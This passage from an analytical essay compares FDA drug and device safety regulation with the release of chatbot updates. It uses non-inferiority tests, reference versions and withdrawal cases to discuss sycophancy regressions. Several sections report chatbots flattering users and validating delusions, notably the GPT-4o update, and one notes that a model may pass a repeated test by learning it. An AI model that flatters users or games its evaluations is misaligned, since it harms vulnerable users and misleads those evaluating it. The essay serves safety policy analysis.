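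The drug returned to the market for patients whom other treatments had not helped or who could not tolerate them. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains that they had to take it without other multiple sclerosis drugs, because combinations might increase the risk. Patients, doctors and infusion centres all had to enrol in a programme called TOUCH. Patients had a brain scan before they started, so that doctors could later tell PML from multiple sclerosis. They had check-ups three and six months after starting, then every six months. Before each infusion, staff went through a checklist, and if any answer suggested a problem, they withheld the drug until the prescribing doctor gave specific permission. If the centre didn't return the checklist, the company generally sent no more of the drug for that patient.

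Following every patient also showed researchers who was most at risk. The danger increases with the length of treatment, with earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and with antibodies to the JC virus, which causes PML. Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025), in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, give these estimates, in which the index measures the level of antibodies:

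| Patients taking natalizumab | Risk of PML |
|---|---|
| No antibodies | 1 in 10,000 |
| Antibodies, index below 1.5 | 1 in 5,882 |
| Index above 1.5 | 1 in 855 |
| Index above 1.5, after two to four years of treatment | 1 in 113 |

Doctors can now avoid nearly all the risk by prescribing natalizumab only to patients without antibodies and retesting them about every six months. Nobody knew how to do this when the FDA let the drug return in 2006.

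It is less clear how many infections the programme has prevented. By February 2024, 3.43 of every 1,000 patients worldwide had developed PML, more than three times the rate in the trials, presumably in part because many had taken the drug for longer. Jones and Katz ended their presentation by asking, "Does it really help?" Early detection probably helps, since patients without symptoms at diagnosis are more likely to survive and recover. The FDA turned the programme into a REMS in 2011.

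### Why these harms were acceptable

Both illnesses are severe, and both drugs went mainly to people for whom the alternatives had failed. Treatment history identified the patients who stood to gain the most. For natalizumab, a blood test now also identifies those at greatest risk. Clozapine has no such test, and its risk did not seem to depend on age, sex or dose. But doctors can detect a drop in white cells before an infection develops, and most cases occur in the first few months, when blood counts are most frequent.

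By contrast, according to its 2023 guidance, the FDA may refuse a drug with modest or highly variable benefits if it can cause serious, irreversible harm that doctors can't easily predict or reduce.

A chatbot update usually doesn't treat a severe illness, and its users usually have adequate alternatives. A developer that wants to release an update with a known serious fault therefore has to rely mostly on identifying the users who should not have it and noticing harm early. The developer also has to accept less harm than the FDA did for these two drugs.

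### Restrictions on an AI update

Most of the FDA's tools have a rough equivalent:

| Drug | AI model update | What the equivalent depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning, Medication Guide | Published list of known limitations | Users read it and recognise the fault when it occurs |
| Narrow indication | Release in one product, or only to users who opt in | Users keep to the intended use |
| Contraindication | Different defaults or no access for minors | The company can tell who is a minor |
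| Test before each supply | Automatic check for signs of a crisis, followed by a switch to a safer model | The check is accurate and the other model really is safer |

OpenAI promised to publish known limitations with each update. This would help people compare versions, but a company can disclose only the limitations it has looked for, so a list for the GPT-4o update would probably not have included sycophancy.

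An opt-in release, such as OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase, limits how many people a fault can affect, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and someone having a breakdown is unlikely to sign up. Offering the new version only when the old one has just failed at a user's task would be closer to clozapine's indication. A programmer would then get the more capable model after the old one failed to fix a bug, while someone asking about a divorce would stay on the old one.

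OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began estimating users' ages in January 2026 to apply stricter settings to those who seemed to be under 18. Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, went further and ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025. Age is easier to estimate than vulnerability but is a poor substitute for it, because an adult considering stopping their medication would still get the ordinary default.

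Extra safeguards in conversations about health or a crisis are closer to clozapine's blood test, because they respond to what is happening to the user. In September 2025, OpenAI said it would start sending conversations showing signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before it answers. There is some evidence that replies can be improved. In a comparison OpenAI published with its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the October version did considerably better than the August version in difficult conversations about mental health. But OpenAI graded the replies, a surrogate for what happens to the people who receive them. It had also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which may be where a distressed user most needs them.

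This check will make many mistakes. Suppose that 2,000 of every million conversations involve a crisis, and that the check detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 1,800 crises, miss 200, and flag 9,980 ordinary conversations, which would make up about 85% of all flags. A false alarm does less harm here than it did to a patient who had to stop taking clozapine, as long as the safer model is nearly as useful. If the safer model mostly refuses to talk and lists telephone numbers, people may learn to hide their distress or turn to a worse chatbot, much as strict blood test requirements kept patients from a drug they needed.

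Developers could also restrict which features a model is used with, as the FDA restricted which drugs natalizumab could be taken with. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. If tests of a new version confirmed the problem, the company could turn memory off in conversations about health and leave it on for coding.

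### Nobody between the model and the user

The most serious objection to these equivalents is that a chatbot has no prescriber. Clozapine's REMS required action from a doctor and a pharmacist, and TOUCH added the staff at the infusion centre. Any of them could stop a patient from getting the next dose. They could also notice things the patient might miss, which matters especially with PML because it can impair thinking. When a chatbot's default model changes, no professional decides whether the new version suits a particular user, and hundreds of millions of people may get it within a day or two.

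Warnings can't fill this gap if users don't notice the fault, and most novices in the debugging experiment didn't. A notice that a new version "may agree with you too readily" relies on users being suspicious just when the model has confirmed what they believe. Most would probably accept the warning in general but think the model was right to agree with them this time.

Over-the-counter drugs have no prescriber either, and the FDA regulates them by requiring them to be safer. US law requires a prescription for drugs that are not safe to use without a practitioner's supervision. To be sold without one, a drug generally has to treat something people can recognise for themselves, have little potential for misuse, and carry a label that ordinary people can follow. Companies may have to test whether shoppers understand the label and can correctly decide whether the drug is suitable for them. The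 permitted dose can also be lower. For ibuprofen, the limit is 1,200 milligrams a day without a prescription and 3,200 with one.

This reply keeps the comparison valid, but developers may not like what it requires. The default version of a general chatbot would have to meet the over-the-counter standard, so an update with a serious known regression in sycophancy could not become the default just because it was much better at coding. The company could still sell the update to customers who check its work, such as a software team that reviews and tests all its code. It could also use the shoppers' test, showing people the list of limitations and seeing whether those most likely to be harmed choose the older version. If they don't, the list is no reason to consider the update safe.

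Even the over-the-counter standard requires more self-knowledge than chatbot users may have. People who buy ibuprofen know they have a headache and can usually tell whether it has gone. But chatbot users who want reassurance about a bad decision may think they have asked for advice, and a sycophantic answer will seem to have helped.

On the other hand, a developer can check every conversation, which a pharmacy can't do for each use of a painkiller. Under TOUCH, too, routine infusions are handled with a checklist, and the doctor is consulted only when an answer is worrying. An automatic check could do part of the prescriber's job if the developer tests it together with the new model before release, including in long conversations. The check would have to stay in place as long as the fault does. The FDA could make clozapine's blood tests voluntary because it could expect psychiatrists to keep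 ordering them, but a chatbot's users have nobody who would keep checking for them.

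## Comparing an update with the version it replaces

Restrictions can limit the harm from a faulty update, but a developer can also keep the version it already runs. That makes the current version the obvious standard for judging the update. The FDA makes a similar comparison in its 510(k) review, where a manufacturer must show that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, called the predicate device. The two devices can have different benefits and risks.

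In a webinar on these reviews, the FDA (2018) contrasted them with premarket approval, in which reviewers assess a device on its own merits. Comparison with a poor predicate sets a low standard, for chatbots as well as devices. If the older GPT-4o was already validating users' delusions, as the New York Times investigation found, an update could match it and still be unacceptable.

### How the FDA compares two devices

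The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) lays out the review as a series of questions:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market? If not, the comparison fails.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, they are equivalent.
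4. If the characteristics differ, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the devices are not equivalent.
5. Are the manufacturer's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

Manufacturers usually answer the last question without a clinical trial. Fewer than 10% of 510(k) submissions contain clinical data, according to the FDA webinar. Manufacturers may instead test the device on a laboratory bench, in animals or in computer simulations.

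The fourth question is probably the most useful for a model update. An update that writes better code raises much the same questions as its predecessor, so the developer can run the same tests on both. An update that remembers past conversations raises the new question of whether flattery has more effect when it builds on weeks of personal history. If the previous version had no memory, it can't serve as a standard for testing this. The second question is less helpful because a chatbot's intended use can stay the same on paper while people start to use it for something else. OpenAI acknowledged such a shift towards personal advice.

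When the comparison reaches the fifth question, the new device may turn out better in one respect and worse in another. The FDA recommends a benefit-risk assessment in two situations, shown in this table:

| | Equal or lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal or greater benefit** | Generally equivalent | Benefit-risk assessment |
| **Less benefit** | Benefit-risk assessment | Generally not equivalent |

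Gemini 4 Carbon would belong in the top right because it gave more correct answers than Argon but also more wrong ones. The assessment doesn't guarantee a favourable result. A device with less benefit will probably fail unless its risks are lower too. The agency also generally expects manufacturers to reduce any added risk, such as through warnings or training.

One of the FDA's six hypothetical examples is a portable infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs into a patient's vein. The predicate, the existing device it is compared with, is a pump for hospital use. The new pump is battery-powered and small enough for ambulances and helicopters, where vibration, heat and knocks make a malfunction more likely. In simulated worst-case conditions, its calibration drifted after repeated use, so it could deliver too much or too little of a drug. The manufacturer showed that more frequent maintenance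 would reduce the risk, and changed the instructions to require it after every 100 hours of mobile use. The FDA would probably find the pump equivalent, because the benefit of treating patients on the way to hospital or in a mass emergency outweighs the remaining risk.

Another example is a laser for toenail fungus. It is safer than its predicate because it uses much less power, but fewer patients responded to it in a clinical study. The manufacturer's photographs were also significantly inconsistent with its data. The FDA would probably find the device not equivalent because its benefit was considerably smaller and uncertain.

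A developer following the pump example would have to measure the new fault, add a safeguard and show that it works. The laser is more like an update that flatters people less but also solves fewer of their problems. The lower risk would not automatically make up for the lost usefulness. But the laser's data were so unreliable that we can't tell from it how the FDA would treat a small, well-measured loss of benefit.

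### Testing whether a worsening is small enough

Reviewers can use the table only if they know whether a risk has increased, and a small increase in a test may be due to chance. In an FDA example, the manufacturer of a synthetic condom had to show that it did not fail much more often than latex condoms. The study was a *non-inferiority* test, which is used to judge whether a new product could plausibly be worse than the old one by more than an acceptable amount. The condom passed, although it slipped slightly more often, and the FDA would probably clear it with a warning that only people allergic to latex should use it.

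The non-inferiority margin is the largest worsening that the tester declares acceptable before running the test. The tester then measures both products, calculates a confidence interval for the difference, and accepts the new product only if the interval's upper limit is below the margin.

Suppose that a developer gives each of two versions of a chatbot 10,000 prompts designed to tempt it into sycophancy. The old version gives a sycophantic answer to 5.0% of them and the new version to 5.6%. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two rates and *n* as the number of prompts for each version, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is

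(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

This comes to 0.6 + 0.6, or about 1.2 percentage points. The update therefore fails if the margin is 1 point and passes if it is 1.5.

The lower limit is just below zero, so a conventional test would find no significant difference between the versions. A company could truthfully announce that sycophancy had not significantly increased, but it could do so more easily by testing less. With 1,000 prompts per version, the same two rates would give an interval from −1.4 to 2.6 points, which includes both no change and a rise of half the old version's rate. In a non-inferiority test, a small sample makes it harder for the developer to pass, because uncertainty raises the upper limit.

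A larger sample makes an update more likely to pass if it really is close to its predecessor. If the developer used 40,000 prompts per version and found the same rates, the upper limit would fall to 0.9, and the update would pass if the margin were 1. The lower limit would be 0.3, so the developer would also know that the new version was more sycophantic. The update would still count as "non-inferior", because the term means only that a product is not unacceptably worse.

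Small samples also cause false alarms. With 10,000 prompts per version and a margin of 1 point, an update that behaved exactly like the old version would fail about one time in ten. If a developer tested 20 behaviours this way and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 88%. With 40,000 prompts per version, false alarms would almost disappear. A drug company would have to recruit thousands more patients for a similar gain in precision, whereas an AI developer mostly needs more computing time and enough prompts that differ in more than wording. Rewording 100 situations 400 times each would make the sample look larger than it is.

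The developer has to set the margin by weighing benefit against risk, and could use the weights from the earlier comparison of Argon and Carbon. If it expects an update to give at least 3 more correct answers per 100 conversations, and considers one more sycophantic answer as bad as two more correct answers are good, it can accept at most 1.5 more sycophantic answers per 100. If it considers a sycophantic answer as bad as three correct ones are good, it can accept at most 1. The developer would also have to estimate how much sycophancy would rise in ordinary use for a given rise on the test, since the test prompts are more likely to elicit sycophancy than most conversations are.

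It has to settle all this before it sees the results, because staff who already know that the upper limit is 1.2 can easily find an argument for a margin of 1.5.

### When small regressions add up

Even a sensible margin can fail if the developer applies it to one update after another. Suppose five updates in a row each raise the rate of sycophantic answers by 0.6 percentage points, and the developer compares each one with the version it replaces, using 10,000 prompts per version and a margin of 1.5 percentage points.

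| Version | Sycophantic answers | Upper limit of the rise since the previous version | Upper limit of the rise since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 5.6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Update 2 | 6.2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Update 3 | 6.8% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Update 4 | 7.4% | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Update 5 | 8.0% | 1.3 | 3.7 |

All five updates pass, but the final version gives 60% more sycophantic answers than the original. If the developer had compared every update with the original, it would have stopped the second one.

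The 510(k) system allows similar chains, because a device the FDA finds equivalent to a predicate can become the predicate for the next device. Critics often cite metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket. Gaffney (2014), in *New FDA Draft Guidance on Bringing New, Innovative Devices to Market*, gives them as an example of how failing to appreciate the differences between successive devices cleared this way can be disastrous for patients. The manufacturer DePuy recalled one such implant, the ASR, in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation to replace it.

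The developer in the table measures each of the five updates correctly and still ends up with a much worse product, whereas with the hip implants, by Gaffney's account, the differences between devices had not been fully understood. Few 510(k) submissions contain clinical data, so a fault that develops over years inside a patient can go unmeasured in every device in the chain. A fixed standard would not have revealed such a fault unless someone had also run a test that could detect it.

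Both problems can affect AI models. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy before April 2025, so comparing the GPT-4o update with a much earlier version would not have helped. A developer that does have a test can easily avoid the accumulation by storing an old model and running it again on new prompts. A device manufacturer may have trouble finding comparable patients with an implant from decades ago.

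The remedy is to keep a fixed reference version and require every update to stay within the margin of it. This limits the total regression, however many updates follow. The developer still needs to compare each update with the latest version. Suppose the reference version has a sycophancy rate of 5%, one update lowers it to 4%, and the next raises it to 5.6%. The second update passes when compared with the reference version, but users see a rise of 1.6 points from the version they were using.

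Before choosing a reference version, the developer should judge whether it is acceptable in its own right. A version that was already too sycophantic, for example, would be a poor choice. If people later use the model in ways that the old tests don't cover, the developer can add tests and run the reference on them. But if the developer replaces the reference whenever it becomes inconvenient, small losses can again add up from one update to the next. It would be safer to change the reference only after a full review, or when a new version is clearly better.

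The FDA also has some protection against chains. When it reviews a new device, it may consider recalls, registries and reports of harm involving similar devices already in use. These can reveal a problem with a whole family of devices, if someone has collected the data.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer must normally make a new submission before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for software that improves whenever its developer retrains it on new data. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

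The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a change control plan for a device that uses AI. The plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes. A modification protocol covers the data, retraining, tests, acceptance criteria and release procedure for each change. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

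The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and they must stay within its intended use. Some of the agency's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming that it can predict instability before it begins |
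| Software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions | Running on more smartphones with suitable cameras | A version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining to detect more misplaced tubes | Also detecting pneumothorax, or air around the lung |

The patient monitor is the closest match to a chatbot update with mixed results. Its manufacturer wants significantly fewer false alarms, but retraining might also make the software miss more unstable patients. The plan therefore sets a non-inferiority margin for sensitivity, the share of unstable patients that the software detects. The manufacturer has to compare each update's sensitivity with the original device's, so a series of small losses can't add up to more than the margin.

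The FDA wants tests that compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. If the device fails to meet the criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and not make the change. The manufacturer also has to keep test data separate from training data. Otherwise the software could do well on the test because it had learned the test cases.

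The law also limits chains of comparisons between different devices. If a predicate has a change control plan, a manufacturer must compare its new device with the predicate as it was before any changes made under the plan. But the modified device can still become a predicate once the FDA clears it in a later submission.

The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The plans can in principle cover software that retrains itself in use, but the agency had not authorised any such device as of late 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. Its approach to systems that resemble chatbots is less settled. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include drafting guidance on generative AI, following its discussion paper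 on the subject (FDA, 2026).

An AI developer could write a similar plan for routine updates. It might allow the release of a version retrained on fresher data if that version answers significantly more questions correctly and its rates of sycophancy and hallucination stay within set margins of a reference version. Otherwise, the developer would keep the old version. A new kind of training reward, a memory feature or an extension to younger users would need a full review.

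OpenAI's April 2025 update would have fallen outside such a plan because it introduced a reward based on users' ratings. The impact assessment might also have helped. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but a plan would have required it to consider in advance how changes that looked beneficial separately might affect one another, and to choose tests accordingly.

The plan would work less well for a new generation of models. The patient monitor needs a new submission if it gains one unexpected ability that its manufacturer wants to advertise. A much more capable chatbot may gain hundreds of unexpected abilities, and its users will discover many of them before the developer does. The developer can't list in advance everything that a far larger model will do differently, the way it can list the changes in a small update to tone or factual knowledge. For those larger releases, the developer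 would need something closer to the independent assessment of premarket approval.

### When the fault can be repaired

A drug's manufacturer often can't remove a side effect without changing the molecule. Clozapine's manufacturer could not remove the risk of agranulocytosis, so the FDA had to choose between accepting that risk and denying patients the benefit. Drug companies can sometimes lower the dose or develop a related drug, but a new drug usually takes years. An AI developer can often retrain and retest a model within weeks, so users may have to wait only a few weeks longer for an update's benefits while the developer fixes a problem.

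This affects how large a benefit must be to justify a known fault. Suppose an update will stay in use for 12 weeks. It provides 3 units of benefit a week over the old version but also does 1 unit of additional harm through sycophancy, which the developer can remove in 2 weeks without losing any of the benefit.

| Choice | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
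| Release the update and leave the fault | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| Wait 2 weeks and release a repaired update | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Release now and repair the update after 2 weeks | 36 | 2 | 34 |

If this were a drug that nobody could repair, only the first two choices would exist, and a regulator would reasonably approve it because the benefit is three times the harm. But the update can be repaired, so leaving the fault in place is no longer the best choice. Waiting for the repair gives up one sixth of the benefit, because the repair takes one sixth of the time that the update will be in use. Waiting is therefore better than leaving the fault whenever the harm is more than one sixth of the benefit, and here it is one third.

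The last row is a good argument against waiting. If the repair will arrive just as quickly either way, releasing the update immediately is better as long as its benefit exceeds its harm during those two weeks. But a company whose launch depends on the repair has more reason to hurry than one that has already launched. If the repair took 8 weeks after an early release, the net benefit would fall to 28, and waiting would be better. Work planned for after approval doesn't always get done. Biogen, for example, did not finish its confirmatory trial of aducanumab. The harm from sycophancy is also less certain than a gain in coding ability.

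This depends on whether developers can remove a regression without losing the improvement that came with it. Some evidence suggests that capability and sycophancy can be separated. Naveed and Fain greatly changed how well a model withstood pushback just by rewriting its instructions, while barely affecting its general knowledge. GPT-5 improved on both capability and sycophancy at once, and OpenAI's October 2025 update, which handled mental health conversations better, came only seven weeks after the version it replaced.

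Other evidence suggests repairs can be harder. New instructions alone were not enough to fix GPT-4o. If most of a model's sycophancy is already there before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found, undoing that stage may not remove it. Some trade-offs may also be partly unavoidable, such as the one between attempting more questions and making more mistakes.

None of these comparisons measured how much of an update's improvement remains after its developer trains out a regression. A developer can measure this by attempting the repair before deciding whether to release the update. It should test each attempt with new prompts, because a model that has failed ten times may pass the eleventh by luck or by learning the test.

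Trying to remove the regression by retraining would also give a better estimate of the benefit at stake. Suppose an update solves 10 more coding problems per 100 than the old version but gives 4 more sycophantic answers per 100. After retraining, it solves 9 more and is no more sycophantic than the old version. To justify releasing the update without retraining, the developer would have to argue that one additional solution, rather than 10, is worth 4 more sycophantic answers.

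## Rare harms, monitoring and withdrawal after release

A developer can fix a fault before release only if it has found the fault. Some harms are too rare to appear in any test a company could afford, and others take longer to develop than the test lasts. The FDA therefore continues to collect evidence after it approves a drug, and sometimes the evidence leads to the drug's withdrawal.

### What a clean trial cannot rule out

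Suppose *n* people take a drug in a trial and none of them has a particular harmful event. If each person's true risk is *p*, the probability of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as ruled out if it would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving for small *p* gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people would not appear in about three out of four trials of that size. Phase 3 trials rarely have more than 3,000 participants, and many of those participants take a placebo.

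When the FDA first approved natalizumab, about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken it for at least a year, and nobody had recognised a case of the brain infection PML. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate was still about 1 in 370. The later estimate from the trials was 1 in 1,000. At that rate, there is about a one in three chance that a group of 1,100 patients would have no cases.

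Larger trials can rule out rarer harms. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew its rotavirus vaccine because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. Two other companies then tested their own rotavirus vaccines in trials of more than 60,000 infants each. Few companies could afford trials this large for every drug, and patients would wait longer for the useful ones.

The rule also assumes that researchers would recognise the event as unusual. PML is so rare that a few cases stand out, but a few extra heart attacks would not. If 10 in 1,000 older patients already have a heart attack each year and a drug raises that to 12, no single case will look suspicious. A trial would need to follow about 43,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

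### Adverse event reports and required studies

Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients can report adverse events to the FDA without having to prove that the drug caused them. The manufacturer must pass on the reports it receives, within 15 days if the event is serious and the label doesn't mention it.

Most adverse events never reach the database. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Analysts can't correct for this by multiplying every count by 17, because the share reported varies with the drug, the reaction and the amount of publicity. The database also doesn't record how many people took each drug, so analysts can't calculate a rate from it.

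Analysts look for unusual proportions in reports of side effects. If liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about one drug and 0.5% of the reports about all others, the ratio of 4 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the drug quadruples the risk. Patients who take it may already have had worse livers, or a newspaper article may have prompted their doctors to report.

Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order a company to study a serious risk after approval, as it did with lecanemab. The agency must first find that reports and its own searches of health records would not be enough. The ordered studies have control groups or at least a known number of patients, so they can measure how often a harm occurs, which voluntary reports can't.

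An AI company could collect reports much faster than the FDA does, since every user already has a thumbs-down button. But a report depends on someone noticing the harm. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found that users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. Voluntary reports would probably miss a larger share of the harm from sycophancy than of drug reactions. A relative or doctor who does notice the harm may not know where to report it.

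### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck had designed it to cause fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than older painkillers. To confirm that it did, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen.

Merck had the results of the trial comparing rofecoxib with naproxen in March 2000. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients who took it had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The article published that November included only 17 of the 20. The trial had no placebo group, so the difference could mean either that rofecoxib damaged the heart or that naproxen protected it. Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA took the question to its advisers in February 2001, and the label did not describe the heart attacks until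 April 2002.

Evidence that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack and stroke came from a Merck trial designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Merck gave 2,586 people either rofecoxib or a placebo. By September 2004, 46 people on rofecoxib had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. That is about one additional event for every 64 people who took the drug. The trial's safety board recommended stopping, and on September 30 Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide.

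David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. Even a much smaller number would make this one of the worst drug disasters on record. Graham's team applied the relative risks from the trials to the number of people who had taken the drug, so the estimate assumes that ordinary patients responded much as trial participants did.

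Adverse event reports could hardly have revealed that rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attacks, because older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, but the clinical trials could have. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in *The Lancet* in 2004 and concluded that the evidence of harm had been strong enough by the end of 2000. Merck and the FDA had much of the data but disagreed with critics about what it meant, and nobody had specified beforehand which result would end sales.

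The argument about naproxen also mattered less than it seemed to. A patient choosing between the two drugs faced a higher risk of heart attack with rofecoxib, whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. AI developers may face a similar argument when an update does worse than its predecessor on a safety test and someone suggests that the old version was unusually good. Even if that were true, users would be better off on that measure with the old version.

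Withdrawing rofecoxib also had drawbacks. In February 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that it could go back on the market, since some patients had healthy hearts and couldn't tolerate other painkillers, but Merck never brought it back.

### Alosetron and the return of GPT-4o

The FDA approved alosetron, which Glaxo Wellcome sold as Lotronex, in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. In one trial of 647 women, 41% of those on the drug had adequate relief throughout three months, compared with 29% on placebo. By November the FDA had reviewed 70 serious cases from ordinary use, some of them fatal. Forty-nine were cases of ischaemic colitis, in which the blood supply to the bowel is reduced, and 21 involved severe constipation. The company withdrew the drug that month, but it later returned to the market.

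Later figures put the risk of ischaemic colitis at about 2 per 1,000 women in the first three months. With a benefit of 12 percentage points, or 120 per 1,000, the break-even weight is about 60, so rejecting the drug on that ground makes sense only if a case of colitis is more than 60 times as bad as three months of relief is good. Irritable bowel syndrome doesn't kill people, and many women with mild symptoms might well set the weight above 60, but the relief was worth far more to women who could barely leave the house.

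Thousands of patients wrote to the FDA to ask for the drug back, and in June 2002 the agency agreed, with restrictions. Only women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved could take it. They started on half the original daily dose. If they tolerated it but it wasn't enough after four weeks, they could go up to the original dose. If four weeks at that dose didn't work, they had to stop. Doctors had to enrol in a programme, and patients signed an agreement that described the risks. Ray Moynihan, a journalist writing in the *BMJ*, asked whether this was regulatory capture or a victory for patients' rights. The restrictions make the second description fairly plausible, because they directed the drug to the people with the most to gain.

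OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It was replacing the model with a newer one, not responding to a safety finding, and it had already rolled back the faulty GPT-4o update in April. Many users protested. Some preferred GPT-4o's writing, while others described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

The FDA had restored access to alosetron for women with severe symptoms, under a doctor's supervision, whereas OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for people with a subscription. Having a subscription doesn't show whether someone benefits from a model or is vulnerable to it, and a person who has become dependent on a chatbot may be especially willing to pay.

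Requests to bring back a model are also harder to interpret than requests to bring back a drug. Women who wanted alosetron had a bowel disease that the drug relieved, and the drug had not created their wish to take it. Someone who misses GPT-4o may have lost a useful tool, or may miss a model that constantly agreed with them, and their protest is the same in both cases. OpenAI still had reason to consider these protests, since abruptly removing a companion can hurt people who depend on it. A developer could give notice, keep the old model available for a fixed period, and apply extra safeguards in the meantime.

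OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It had already published a comparison in which clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. Families had also sued the company over suicides they blamed on conversations with GPT-4o, though a lawsuit, like an adverse event report, doesn't establish what caused the harm.

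### One in a million, every week

OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A harm that affects one in a million of those users each week affects 1,200 people. By the rule of three, a developer would have to observe 3 million users for a week without a case to rule out that rate. No set of test conversations comes close to a week of ordinary use by that many people.

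Some of the relevant events are much more common than that. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how many showed signs of serious distress or dependence in a given week. The last column of the table shows how many users the same shares would represent at 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
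|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare, so the estimates could change considerably as its methods improve.

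These counts don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, just as a count of heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib doesn't show how many the drug caused. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users even if it makes nobody worse. Talking to it may have helped some of them.

A randomised comparison could detect a small rise in a rare harm. Suppose an update raises the weekly share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.165%. The developer would need about 1.1 million users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise within a week. Groups that large would be impractical in a drug trial, but each would be only about 0.1% of OpenAI's users.

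The developer can also replay a worrying conversation with the old version to see whether it would have answered better, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both drugs at the same time. Both methods are limited because the developer sees only what people type, not what they do afterwards. For example, an update that made suicidal users hide their plans would appear to reduce suicide risk.

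### Faster withdrawal and faster exposure

The number of people a rare fault harms before its withdrawal is roughly

users × weekly rate of harm × weeks until withdrawal

AI companies do far better than drug companies on the last factor and far worse on the first. Rofecoxib was on sale for more than five years. American pharmacies filled about 107 million prescriptions for it, or around 9 million person-years of use if each lasted a month. The faulty GPT-4o update was in use for about four days, but with 500 million weekly users that could be as much as 5.5 million person-years. A harm that is equally likely at any moment of use could therefore have had about 60% as much opportunity to occur as in all of rofecoxib's years on the American market, though a harm that develops slowly, such as dependence, would have had very little time to appear.

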